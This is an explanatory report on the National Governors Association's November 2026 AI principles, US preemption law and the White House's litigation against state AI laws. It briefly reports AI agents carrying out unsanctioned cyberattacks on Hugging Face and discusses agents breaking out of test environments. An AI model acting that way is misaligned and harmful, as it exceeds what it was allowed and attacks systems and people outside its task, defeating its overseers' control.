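# The National Governors Association's November 2026 proposal for dividing AI oversight between the federal government and the states

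## Background: how federal law overrides state law, and what the governors' association is

The National Governors Association (NGA) is the organisation through which the governors of the US states and territories lobby the federal government. On 22 November 2026 it published six principles for governing artificial intelligence. According to *‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the plan would have Washington handle the national and international risks that arise as companies develop AI, while states would keep the power to govern how people and organisations use it. The principles respond to attempts by the White House and members of Congress to override state AI laws. Whether and how Washington can do that depends on constitutional law.

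### How federal law displaces state law

Congress and a state legislature can both regulate the same business. When their laws conflict, federal law prevails under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which calls it "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires state judges to follow it. When federal law displaces state law, lawyers call it preemption, and it is routine. *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), lists drugs and medical devices, banking, air transport, securities, car safety and tobacco among the industries that preemptive federal statutes shape. In each case, courts try to determine what Congress intended, starting with the text of the statute.

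Sometimes a federal law explicitly overrides state laws, which is called express preemption. Suppose Congress required chatbot companies to check their users' ages and added that no state may enforce a law related to age checks on chatbots. The federal law would override a state law requiring a stricter check. Small differences in wording matter a good deal because the Supreme Court reads "related to" more broadly than, for instance, "covering".

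Congress can also displace state law without mentioning the states. For example, it might create an agency that licenses every large AI model, inspects its training, approves its release and fines companies that break the rules. If a state then required its own licence, a court might find that the federal scheme was so thorough that it left no room for state regulation. The state licence would then be invalid even if it didn't conflict with the federal one. This is called field preemption, and the Supreme Court has found it in alien registration, nuclear safety and locomotive equipment.

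Conflict preemption requires an actual conflict between state and federal law. If federal law required companies to delete children's chat logs after 30 days and a state required them to keep the logs for a year, no company could obey both. A conflict also exists when a company could obey both laws but the state law would defeat the federal law's purpose. Suppose Congress let companies choose among several ways of labelling AI-generated video so that it could learn which worked best, and one state required a single method. Companies could obey both laws by using that method everywhere, but Congress would not learn how the methods compared. Courts also interpret impossibility fairly broadly. As Adkins and colleagues explain, a company may be able to plead impossibility even if it could have asked federal officials for permission to follow the state law, or could have stopped selling the product.

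An express preemption clause does not rule out implied preemption. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that federal car-safety regulation displaced certain injury claims under state law, although the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover them. An AI statute with a narrow preemption clause could therefore override more state law than the clause covers. The presumption against preemption favors the states. Under it, courts should not read a federal law as overriding the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless Congress clearly meant it to. But the Supreme Court has applied the presumption inconsistently, and since a 2016 decision lower courts have disagreed about whether it applies to express clauses at all. Courts would probably have to decide some of the questions about how much state law a future AI statute overrides.

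### Floors, ceilings and exceptions

Congress also decides how much room to leave the states. Suppose a federal law gave AI developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. If that standard were a federal floor, meaning a minimum that states may exceed, a state could require the report within 24 hours. If it were a federal ceiling, no state could require more than the federal law does. In its standing policy, *Principles of Federalism*, the National Governors Association asks Congress to set floors when it preempts state law, so that states with stricter standards can keep enforcing them. The association judges any preemption proposal against this policy. Under a floor, a company operating nationally may still face many different state rules above the minimum. Supporters of preemption cite uniformity as one of its main benefits, along with the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents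 tend to cite the value of letting states experiment and citizens' easier access to lawmakers closer to home.

A savings clause is a provision in a federal statute that lists the state laws the statute leaves in force. Its effect depends heavily on its exact wording, according to a one-page guide from Duke University (2022). For example, if Congress overrode state laws on the design of AI systems but saved state laws on child safety, lawyers would soon be arguing over a state law on chatbots that act as companions for teenagers, because it concerns both child safety and design.

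Congress could also save generally applicable laws, which apply whether or not AI is involved. A fraud law, for example, covers a swindler who has a model write his emails as well as one who writes them himself. Saving such laws would let a state keep prosecuting both kinds of fraud, but it would not necessarily let the state pass a new law aimed at AI, such as a requirement to label synthetic voices.

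A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing certain AI laws for a set period. Proposals to override state law for a limited time have continued into 2026. In *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, Kelley (2026) reported on a bipartisan House plan released that June. The effect of a temporary ban depends on what Congress enacts with it. If Congress writes no rules of its own, only generally applicable laws remain, and only if Congress has exempted them from the ban.

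### Limits on the president and on Congress

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. A president can use one to tell the Justice Department to sue a state, or to tell an agency to start drafting a regulation. He ordinarily cannot use one to cancel a state law, because preemption depends on what Congress intended, and Congress has no part in writing the order. President Trump's December 2025 order on a national AI framework did not, by itself, cancel any state law.

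There is an exception when Congress has given an agency power over a subject. A regulation that the agency issues under that power can preempt state law much as a statute can. Court disputes that follow an executive order are therefore often about whether an existing statute gives the agency the authority it is using. The governors' *Principles of Federalism* is stricter than the courts, holding that only an Act of Congress may preempt state law.

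Congress can regulate people and companies, but it cannot order state governments to regulate for it. This is known as the anti-commandeering rule. The leading recent case is *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018). A 1992 federal law barred states from authorising sports betting, which New Jersey wanted to allow. The Supreme Court struck the law down, with seven justices behind the central holding, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* recounts. The federal government had argued that the law was ordinary preemption. The majority answered that preemption rests on a federal law that regulates private actors, whereas this law was, in words that SCOTUSblog quotes, "a direct command to the States". The Court also saw no difference between forbidding states to pass a law and forcing them to pass one.

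Under this rule, Congress could require every AI developer to submit new models to federal testers, and could bar states from adding their own tests. But it could not order Ohio's legislature to enact a testing law or Ohio's officials to run the tests. To get their help, Congress would have to ask for it or offer money. In their policy, the governors accept conditions on federal money only where a statute states them clearly and they fit the programme's purpose.

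A bare moratorium comes close to what *Murphy* prohibits, because it tells states what not to do and regulates no company. Its defenders can point to the same opinion, where the Court treated a 1978 statute that stops states from regulating airline fares as valid preemption. The Court reasoned that the statute, however Congress had phrased it, gave airlines a federal right to set fares free of state control. Congress could try to frame an AI moratorium as a similar right for AI companies, but it is uncertain whether courts would accept that without a federal scheme for AI behind it.

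None of this lets a state disregard a valid federal law. The governors state firmly in their policy that states cannot nullify one and that governors should avoid suggesting otherwise. They may criticise it, challenge it in court, or decline to use state resources to enforce it.

### Rules on development and rules on use

The AI debate adds a distinction, absent from preemption doctrine, between development rules and use rules. A development rule governs how a developer builds, tests or releases an AI model. For example, it might require a company to check before release whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon. A use rule governs how people, businesses or agencies apply AI. For example, it might require employers to tell job applicants when software has scored their applications. Such an employer may have had no contact with the people who built the software and may not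 know which model it runs on.

Development rules often cover only frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Lawmakers often identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them, for example more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Computation is a rough measure of capability, but a developer can estimate it before training begins and so know in advance whether the law will apply.

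### The National Governors Association

The NGA dates from 1908. Its members are the governors of the 50 states and of five territories: American Samoa, Guam, the Northern Mariana Islands, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. The chair and vice chair come from opposite parties, and the chair alternates between the parties each year, according to Governing's *A Growing Rift Between Governors*. For 2026–27 the chair is Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, who took over from the Republican Kevin Stitt of Oklahoma. The vice chair is Mike Braun, the Republican governor of Indiana.

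Moore and Braun also lead the nine-member executive committee, which now holds most of the association's authority over policy. Peck (2026) writes in *NGA Announces New Executive Committee, Commemorates the Power of Service to Close* that the committee has general authority over all policy issues and primary jurisdiction over federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states. Members serve for a year, and the committee currently has five Republicans and four Democrats.

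Standing committees of governors used to draft the association's policy statements and bring them to a meeting of the membership. The procedure set out in the National Governors Association's *Proposed Policy Positions and Amendments* (1994) required a two-thirds vote to adopt a statement that a committee had amended, and most positions lapsed after two years. Under a newer procedure, the executive committee adopts the *Principles of Federalism*, which stay in force until the committee amends or revokes them. Josh Stein of North Carolina, a Democrat, and Phil Scott of Vermont, a Republican, worked on the latest revision. Stateline's *Governors and lawmakers say they’re getting serious about states’ rights* (2026) previewed it in August, and the association completed it in September. The principles now list AI as an emerging area of conflict with Washington.

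The November principles came instead through a smaller group, the Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance. Its four leaders, Moore, Braun, Stein and Spencer Cox of Utah, all sit on the executive committee, so the document has backing from the association's leadership, but it is not a pledge by all 55 governors.

The NGA is a membership association with no power to make law, so even a unanimous vote would bind nobody. Its staff can only try to persuade Congress, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Governors' Association* (2006). Governors can ignore a position they dislike and sign state laws that contradict it. They can also leave the association, as Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan did in 2025. JB Pritzker of Illinois and Gavin Newsom of California threatened to follow her that year unless the NGA opposed the deployment of National Guard troops across state lines. Legislatures,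 not governors, write state laws, and they have no seat in the NGA.

The association can offer Congress evidence that the two parties agree. Raymond Scheppach, its executive director from 1983 to 2011, told Governing that consensus among governors was hard to reach but carried a lot of weight with Congress. In the 1990s the NGA helped to shape federal policy on welfare and on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Scheppach thinks its influence in Washington has shrunk since then, so Congress may not adopt what the governors propose on AI.

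### Why the question was open in November 2026

By then states had passed AI laws on subjects such as child protection, fraud and privacy, but Congress had neither enacted a general framework for AI nor settled whether to stop the states from regulating it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and in December negotiators dropped an attempt to revive the ban in a defence bill, according to a timeline in the law firm Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*. The three-year House plan of June 2026 had not become law when members left Washington for the midterm elections. Sloan (2026), in *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*, reported on 1 October that governors in Maryland, California, Illinois, Oregon and Virginia had taken steps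 on AI within the past month, while lawmakers in Washington agreed on little. Voters then elected a new Congress, due to sit in January 2027, and the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) presents the November principles as advice to members of that Congress as they write a framework.

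## What the governors proposed in November 2026

### How the proposal arose

The November principles appeared less than eight weeks after Wes Moore announced the group that would write them. On 1 October, he told Sloan of the Associated Press that he and Mike Braun would develop a framework for AI, and that other governors from both parties planned to take part. He cited federal inaction, saying that Washington had "a unique leadership role" and that in its absence "the governors cannot just sit on our hands".

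Moore blamed both the president and Congress, which had recessed until after the midterms without dealing with AI. That week Trump had met AI executives at the White House and signed a voluntary accord with them that provides for internal and external reviews. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Moore called the meeting a "billionaire boys club" and asked who in the room had argued for more transparency. Republican governors had also been pressing Washington, including Spencer Cox of Utah two weeks earlier. That makes it harder to read Moore's announcement as campaigning, though he was up for re-election that November.

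On 14 September Cox called on Congress to set "a consistent national framework for the development of frontier AI". According to KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*, he wanted developers to report safety incidents, outsiders to evaluate the most advanced models, and the law to protect employees who raise concerns. He also wanted the United States to stop selling China the components it needs. He said he was not asking for a moratorium on development. In a television interview the day before, he had cited the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents carried out unsanctioned cyberattacks on a platform for machine-learning models, and said he was "embarrassed by the response from Congress".

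Earlier in the year, Cox had sounded less willing to leave the regulation of AI development to the federal government. Nextgov's *Republican governor asserts states' right to legislate AI* (2026) reports that in February he supported states' power to regulate aspects of both the development and the deployment of AI, and stressed the harm that new technologies do to children. His two positions are compatible only if the national framework sets minimum rules that Utah could add to.

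Cox had also opposed the ban on state AI laws that the Senate stripped from the 2025 budget bill. The Republican Governors Association's *Republican Governors Praise One Big Beautiful Bill* describes a letter that he and 16 other Republican governors signed, addressed to Senate Majority Leader John Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson. The signatories praised the rest of the bill but complained that the ban would undo the states' work to protect people from the "misuse of artificial intelligence". Their complaint was more about how AI is used than how it is developed, a distinction that the governors later drew in their 2026 proposal.

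The group that Moore announced became the Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance, led by two Democrats and two Republicans. The name echoes the Trump administration's talk of AI dominance, which may make the document easier for Republicans in Congress to support. The National Governors Association also wants the principles to help its members build a shared approach and make their states' AI laws more consistent, whatever Congress does.

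### The six principles

Stanciuc summarises all six principles. Charles (2026) quotes some of their wording in *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI*, a critical article for the conservative site Townhall.

Most of the dispute with Washington is about the principle on federal and state roles. As Stanciuc describes it, Washington would handle the dangers of building AI that reach beyond any one state, and each state would keep regulating AI's use in the fields it already oversees. For example, Washington would step in if a company were about to release a model that could help someone make a nerve agent. If an insurer in Indianapolis used the same model to deny claims, Indiana's insurance regulator would handle it just as if a clerk had denied them.

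The governors' proposal looks like a concession because it divides AI oversight in roughly the same place as two federal proposals. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* records that the White House has proposed that states stay out of AI development, and a House draft from June would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). How much the governors are conceding depends on whether they would let Congress cancel state rules on AI development or only want it to write some of its own.

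Charles reports that in the document the governors ask the federal government to lead on national security, infrastructure and international cooperation. The inclusion of infrastructure is slightly surprising, because much of AI's infrastructure consists of data centres, which governors have lately wanted more control over. Sloan describes Cox and Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, as cracking down on their development, and Moore signed an order in September setting new rules for them. Presumably the governors want Washington to lead on matters that cross state lines, such as the supply of electricity, but not to choose where data centres are built.

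Another principle's slogan is "Advance innovation AND protect the public". The governors argue that the United States "will not win the AI technological race" unless the public trusts AI to be safe and expects to benefit from it. Cox said, "We don't have to choose between innovation and safety." That is often true. For example, a hospital may be more willing to buy a diagnostic tool that has been independently tested. But a rule that holds back every new model for two months of testing does slow innovation, even if the delay is worth it, and the slogan offers little help to legislators choosing between two months and two weeks.

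The governors also want governments to help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Moore went a little further in the announcement, saying workers should "have a voice in deployment of new technology", which could mean anything from consultation to a union veto. The association had already begun separate work on jobs. The National Governors Association's *NGA Launches Working Group on AI & the Future of Work* describes a group that hears from experts every two months and was due to deliver a roadmap to governors in November 2026. The roadmap was to survey existing state and federal policy and suggest ways for governors to reorganise their own workforces around AI. The association also announced a $1 million partnership on state AI policy in Oklahoma City with RAISE US, an organisation that helps workers move into an AI economy. The National Governors Association's *NGA, RAISE US Announce $1 Million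 Partnership* lists its co-founders as Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, Braun's predecessor as governor of Indiana. None of this depends on Congress, and it is probably the least contentious part of the plan.

Under the principle on evidence, safeguards should match credible, evidence-based risks, and governments should review them regularly as the technology changes. Moore has a personal reason to want these reviews, since he told Sloan that parts of an AI order he signed in 2024 are "antiquated now". The demand for evidence is harder to apply. A hiring tool that has rejected thousands of applicants leaves records for a regulator to study, but a model still in training has no such record, and lawmakers would want to act on the worst risks before one exists. If Congress proposed a rule against releasing models that help people make biological weapons, a company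 could cite this principle to oppose it because nobody had yet carried out such an attack with the model. A safety researcher could cite the same principle to support the rule because the model had given dangerous help in tests. The principle rules out safeguards with no evidence behind them, but it doesn't settle whether test results are enough.

The governors ask that federal and state rules avoid duplication and conflict. For example, a developer might have to report the same security breach to Washington and to 12 states, each with its own form and definition of a serious breach. The states could solve most of this problem by accepting a copy of the federal report. They would have to agree to do so, but no federal preemption would be needed. This shows why the association wants governors as well as members of Congress to read the document.

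Finally, rules should not favour larger companies or keep smaller ones out of the market. The usual worry is fixed costs. If complying with a testing rule costs $2 million a year, a company with billions in revenue will barely notice, while a start-up with ten employees may give up. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, or apply the rule only to models trained with a lot of computation, which few start-ups can afford. The computation threshold suits dangerous capabilities better, because a small company with a very capable model can do as much harm as a large one. Both sides of the preemption debate can use this principle, since a start-up also has fewer lawyers to track 50 different state laws.

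### Independent reviews and incident reports

According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported two more specific proposals in the plan: independent safety reviews of advanced AI models, and a requirement that developers report serious security breaches and safety incidents. Cox had asked Congress for both in September, so the proposals may well have come from his letter.

Both are development rules in the sense used here, because they apply to the company that builds the model. Under the governors' division, they would seem to belong to the federal government. A review would look for problems before they hurt anyone. For example, outside testers might spend several weeks trying to get a model to write working malware, then report what they found to the developer, the government or the public. Who gets the report matters a good deal, because if only the developer sees the results, it can release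 the model anyway without anyone else knowing about the problems.

Incident reports give officials a record of what has already gone wrong, which the principle on evidence requires. If six developers each report that an agent has broken out of a test environment, a regulator can see a pattern that no single developer could. The Hugging Face attack that troubled Cox would presumably count as a serious incident. It is less clear whether a developer should report an agent that tried to break out and failed, although such an attempt can be just as informative.

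Reviews and reports are also modest demands, because a company could comply with both and still release a model that reviewers considered dangerous, unless another rule let the government stop it. The governors are asking for information about frontier models, and Stanciuc does not describe any licence or power to block a release.

### What the governors require before Congress overrides state law

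On *Bloomberg This Weekend*, the four leaders urged Congress to be careful about overriding state AI laws, Stanciuc reports, and asked it to work with the states on national standards that avoid conflicting rules. This is milder than the 2025 letter from Republican governors, who wanted a preemption provision removed, because the four accept that there will be national standards and want to help write them.

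According to Charles, the November document warns that governors will judge any effort to preempt state law against the National Governors Association's *Principles of Federalism*. That policy dates from 1993, and before September 2026 the association had last revised it in 2015.

AI was one of several reasons for the revision. The old text dealt with complaints such as unfunded mandates, which are federal requirements that states must meet without federal money. The newer disputes concerned the National Guard, elections and disaster aid. North Carolina and Vermont, whose governors led the redrafting, had joined a lawsuit over an attempt to make more than $1 billion of disaster aid depend on how states count ballots. John Dinan, a political scientist at Wake Forest University who advised the association, told Stateline that both parties had used federalism opportunistically, depending on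 who held power in Washington. Cox made a similar point and said he was proud of Republicans who still believed in federalism while their party held the presidency.

The policy starts from a presumption against federal action. Under it, Congress should act only where the Constitution gives it explicit authority, and only on problems that are national in scope and that individual states or regional compacts have proved unable to handle. Congress should leave state law alone unless the national interest is at risk. The governors call preemption "highly discouraged" in areas of traditional state responsibility, which include public health and safety, insurance, education, contracts, torts and business regulation. Most rules on how AI is used fall in these areas. Many rules on how it is developed might too, since a law about how a company tests its product is a business regulation.

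If Congress preempts state law, the governors want it to say so clearly in a statute and to go only as far as a stated national objective requires. Where possible, Congress should accommodate what states did before the federal law. States should be able to keep standards similar to the national one, continue enforcing stricter ones, and enforce the national standard themselves.

In 2018 the association simply asked for federal action to set floors, which states can exceed at any time. The 2026 policy is close to that, but it protects states that "have developed stricter standards", which taken literally covers only standards that already exist when Congress acts. A state that wrote a stricter law the following year would have to rely on another passage, under which preemption should not displace "supplemental state statutes" unless there is a clearly articulated national interest. Congress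 could therefore block later laws by articulating such an interest. Since states have probably not yet written most of the AI laws they will eventually want, a true floor would serve them better. However, the 2026 policy includes the condition about state enforcement, which a request for floors alone does not.

### The test applied to an invented bill

Suppose a member of Congress introduced a bill on frontier models. Developers would have to submit each new model to a federal testing office before release and report serious incidents within 72 hours. No state could enforce any law "related to" the development of AI models. Only the federal office could enforce the act, which would take effect on the day the president signed it. The bill's stated purpose would be to keep untested and dangerous models from reaching the public.

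Suppose also that three states already had relevant laws. New Jersey requires incident reports within 24 hours, Colorado requires them within 72 hours, and Oregon forbids AI companies to sack employees who warn state officials about a danger. (All three laws are invented, like the bill.)

The bill has a good basis in Congress's enumerated power to regulate interstate commerce, since AI companies sell their models across the whole country. Testing is also a national problem, because people in every state can usually get a model once a company releases it in one, and much of what a tester would need to know about weapons is classified. The case for federal incident reporting is less clear. New Jersey and Colorado already collect reports, so the bill's sponsor would have to show that their efforts had proved inadequate. She might argue that neither state can learn of incidents that a company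 has no duty to report there.

The bill also meets the clear-statement requirement, because it expressly preempts state law and Congress would enact it. If the president tried to do the same thing by executive order, the governors would reject the order at this step without considering its contents.

The preemption is too broad. Federal testing might justify displacing a state's own testing programme if the two would interfere with each other, but it doesn't justify displacing Oregon's law about employees who warn of dangerous models. An employee who reports that her company has hidden a model from the federal testers is helping the act to work. However, courts read "related to" broadly, and Oregon's law is plausibly related to developing models. The sponsor could fix this by preempting only state laws that require testing before release.

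The bill would still fail all four remaining conditions. It doesn't accommodate earlier state action, because it voids existing state laws on the day it takes effect. New Jersey would lose its stricter deadline, and Colorado would lose a deadline identical to the federal one. No state attorney general could sue a developer for ignoring the 72-hour rule, even if the federal office was short of staff or uninterested. To meet the conditions, the bill would have to leave the New Jersey and Colorado laws in place and let states enforce the federal standard.

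Under these amendments, developers would have a single national testing regime and a national minimum for incident reports. A company operating in every state would in practice have to meet New Jersey's 24-hour deadline, and any state could sue it. Someone who supported the original bill because it promised one rule for the whole country might see little point in passing the amended one.

The governors' two documents are also in tension over Colorado's law. The November principles oppose duplication, which includes two identical reporting duties, but the *Principles of Federalism* would keep both duties. The governors could reconcile the documents by letting one report satisfy both laws. Colorado would keep its power to enforce the duty, and the company would file only one form. This would work for reporting but would be harder for testing, because a state that wanted to check the results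 for itself would have to run the tests again.

### The governors' case

The governors argue in part that somebody has to deal with the harms AI is already causing, and Congress has not. Moore says the states are filling a gap that Washington left, and he told Sloan that nothing in the president's accord with the companies made him think the governors' work was unnecessary. Their argument is strong against preempting state laws without replacing them, but weaker against a bill like the hypothetical one above, which would narrow the gap.

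The argument from trust is more interesting because it uses the administration's goal of beating China as a reason for regulation. If parents think chatbots are dangerous for their children and workers expect AI to take their jobs, they will resist it, and companies will find it harder to sell products or build data centres. Sloan's report gives this some support. Governors once competed for data centres but now restrict them because voters are hostile to them. But public distrust would support a good federal law just as well as a good state one, so to justify state power the governors must also argue that states are better placed to protect people.

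The *Principles of Federalism* says that dividing power promotes innovation and keeps laws responsive to local needs. As an example, Stein told Stateline that Mississippi found a better way to teach children to read and that other states are now "aggressively copying it". A state might similarly test whether it helps to make employers disclose that software scored a job application. If the rule didn't help, only that state would have spent time on it.

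The comparison works well for use rules but less well for development rules, because a reading programme in Mississippi doesn't change how anyone teaches in Ohio, whereas a developer that changes a model to satisfy one state may well sell the changed model everywhere. This is a reason to divide oversight roughly as the governors propose, and a better one than any in their announcement.

Cox also makes a broader argument about politics. He told Stateline that when so much depends on Washington, presidential elections "feel kind of life or death". Applied to AI, his point would be that a single national policy can reverse completely every four years, while 50 state policies are unlikely to change all at once. Companies that want stable rules might find some merit in this, but they would have to weigh it against the difficulty of following 50 policies.

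Charles is unimpressed by all of it. He complains that the governors want a say in regulating a technology they admit government doesn't understand well. That complaint applies equally to Congress, so it doesn't help decide which level of government should go first.

### What remains undefined

The governors' division depends on where development ends, and it is unclear where they would draw that line. A hospital in Salt Lake City, for example, might take a general-purpose model and train it further on its own patients' records. The hospital would be using AI to provide health care, which Utah regulates, but it would also be changing how the model works, as a developer does. If further training counts as development, states would lose control over much of what their own hospitals, schools and police departments do with AI. If it counts as use, a state could regulate a lot of model-building.

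It is also unclear who would run the independent reviews. A federal agency could do them with its own staff, or approve private reviewers and let developers choose among them. The developer would then probably pay the reviewer, and a reviewer who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. States might run reviews too. Cox asked Congress to provide for evaluations, which suggests a federal scheme, but the condition that states may enforce national standards would still give them some role.

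The most important gap in the November principles is that they leave unclear whether states would give up their existing rules on AI development. The principles could be an offer to do so, since Washington would handle the risks of development, or they could mean only that Washington should do its part while states remain free to keep stricter rules. Charles's report that the governors will hold any preemption to the *Principles of Federalism* favours the second reading, because that policy protects stricter state standards and makes no exception for AI development. On that reading, the governors are conceding much less than their division of roles suggests. A congressional negotiator would want to know which reading is correct before offering anything in return, and perhaps the four leaders have not agreed on an answer themselves.

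It is unclear how many governors support the plan. The executive committee, which adopts the *Principles of Federalism*, includes governors as far apart politically as Jeff Landry of Louisiana and Maura Healey of Massachusetts, according to the National Governors Association's *Highlights from the 2026 NGA Summer Meeting* (2026). The association identifies only the council's four leaders in its announcement of the November principles. Moore said in the announcement that governors "from across the country agree that AI poses both opportunities and risks", but a governor could agree with that and still refuse to give up a state law on frontier models.

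## The White House case for one national standard

The White House agrees with the governors that the federal government should oversee AI development. It also wants Congress to override many state rules on how people use AI, and since December 2025 it has tried to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress.

### The argument

President Trump made the case in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which he signed on 11 December 2025. He argued that 50 different sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups, that some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders.

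The White House's strongest complaint is probably that a state's AI laws can affect people outside its borders. When a developer changes a model to satisfy one state and then sells the new version everywhere, that state's legislature has made a decision for people in the other 49 states, who cannot vote its members out.

Trump also wrote that the country is in a race with "adversaries", by which he presumably meant China above all, and that American companies can win only if they are free of cumbersome regulation. If a state's testing rule delays an American model by two months, the developer's Chinese competitors face no such delay, and the whole country bears any resulting harm to trade or security. A state legislature has little reason to consider that harm, since nobody holds it responsible for the country's position abroad. The White House can fairly say that the government responsible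 for defence and trade should decide whether such a rule is worth the delay.

The complaint about 50 sets of rules supports uniformity, but a strict federal law would be just as uniform as a lax one. The argument about China supports light regulation, so it would also count against a strict federal law. The governors could therefore accept a single national standard for development and still want it to be strict.

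Trump offered little evidence that state laws had slowed anyone down. He gave no estimate of their cost, and he credited his policies with trillions of dollars of investment that companies had committed while states were passing AI laws. He would probably answer that the technology is still in its "earliest days" and that some of the most demanding laws, including Colorado's, had not yet taken effect.

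### Suing the states

A president cannot cancel a state law, so Trump told the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. She could argue that a law interferes with interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. The task force dates from 9 January 2026, when she announced it to her staff in the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026).

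A state law stays in force until a court blocks it. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* describes a long process in which the Commerce Department refers a law to the task force, the Justice Department sues, and a judge grants an injunction. In practice, the Justice Department went to court before the Commerce Department had published any referrals.

Its first target was Colorado, the only state whose AI law Trump had singled out in the order. The law would have required developers of AI systems, and businesses using them, to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block the law before it took effect on 30 June, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The Justice Department joined the case later that month. In *Federal Government Intervenes in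 Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, the law firm Proskauer says it thinks this was the government's first attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law.

The Justice Department argued that Colorado's AI law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. A bank's model might approve 60% of white applicants and 45% of black applicants because their credit histories differ, without anyone intending the gap. In the department's view, a state that makes the bank close that gap is making it treat people differently because of their race. The department also objected that the law excused some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defended the suit by arguing that no state should make a model change a truthful answer to serve diversity policy.

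Colorado could reply that the bank has other ways to close the gap. For example, the bank might find that rent payments predict repayment better than credit history does, and use them for everyone. Federal employment law has also long penalised some practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. The department's case is stronger against the exemption for diversity, because the state openly treated some discrimination as acceptable.

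The courts may never rule on these arguments. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that by July Colorado had repealed the law and adopted a revised version. The administration can count that as a success, but legislators had already delayed the original law and were trying to amend it before xAI sued. The suit may have led them to act sooner.

In August the Justice Department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota, which had banned AI tools that turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. The department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its opinion in someone else's case, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). This is awkward for a White House that boasts of its own law against deepfake abuse, though the department could answer that Minnesota's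 law can be unlawful even if its aim is good.

As of December 2026, the Justice Department does not appear to have won a ruling against any state AI law. It has created another AI task force, but that group's job is to coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

The equal protection argument also applies to only some state laws. It might defeat laws on discrimination, but the administration would need a different argument against laws such as those requiring developers to report safety incidents.

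### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts have long inferred that this power also limits what states can do to that commerce when Congress has passed no law on the subject, a limit known as the dormant Commerce Clause. LawAI, a group that studies law and AI, reads the order as a sign that the task force will use this doctrine against state AI laws.

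The main rule is that states may not favour their own businesses over those of other states. A law requiring Texans to buy AI models from Texan developers would almost certainly fail. But state AI laws seldom discriminate like this, so the administration would have to argue that a law can be unconstitutional because of its effects in other states, even if it treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike.

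The Supreme Court made that argument much harder to make in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in pens too small to turn around in. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. The producers said they would have to change farms across the country to keep selling in California, because of how their supply chains work. All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws with large effects in other states.

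A state AI law could work in much the same way. Suppose California allowed companies to sell a model to Californians only if they had tested whether it could help someone make biological weapons. A developer in Texas, like a pig farmer in Iowa, might have to change how it works at home or stop selling in California. The administration can reply that a farmer can raise some pigs to California's standard and others more cheaply, while a developer cannot split one training run between states. That is a real difference, but the pork producers had claimed that they couldn't practically separate their products either, and they still lost.

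The administration has a better reply under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court strike down an even-handed state law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Six justices in the pork case wanted to keep some version of this test. Five thought the producers had plausibly claimed a substantial burden, but one of them, Justice Barrett, voted against the producers because she didn't think judges could weigh the burden against the benefits. The Justice Department might win if it could prove that a state AI law imposed very large costs for little benefit.

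It would need good evidence of both. Companies' costs can at least be measured in dollars, but a rule on dangerous models is meant to reduce the chance of a disaster, and a judge would have to decide how much that reduction is worth. Three justices in the pork case thought courts are not equipped to weigh such different things. The other justices might hesitate to dismiss a state's estimate of a risk that experts disagree about.

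The administration would have a stronger case if two states made demands that no single model could satisfy. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law requiring curved mudguards on lorries, partly because Arkansas required straight ones. The AI equivalent might be one state requiring developers to remove certain biology papers from training data while another required them to leave the papers in. Such conflicts are probably rare. When states differ only in strictness, a developer can comply with all of them by following the strictest rule, though this is expensive.

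These difficulties would not matter if Congress acted, because Congress can override state laws that courts would otherwise uphold. So even if the administration lost in court, it could still be right that one state should not set policy for the rest.

### The missing list and the broadband money

Much of the order depends on which state AI laws the Commerce Department identifies as "onerous". Trump gave the department 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation naming them. At a minimum, it had to include laws that make models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The department could also praise state laws that promote innovation.

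It missed the deadline. In April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the delays were raising doubts about how hard the administration could push the states. In June, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported that the list was still unpublished.

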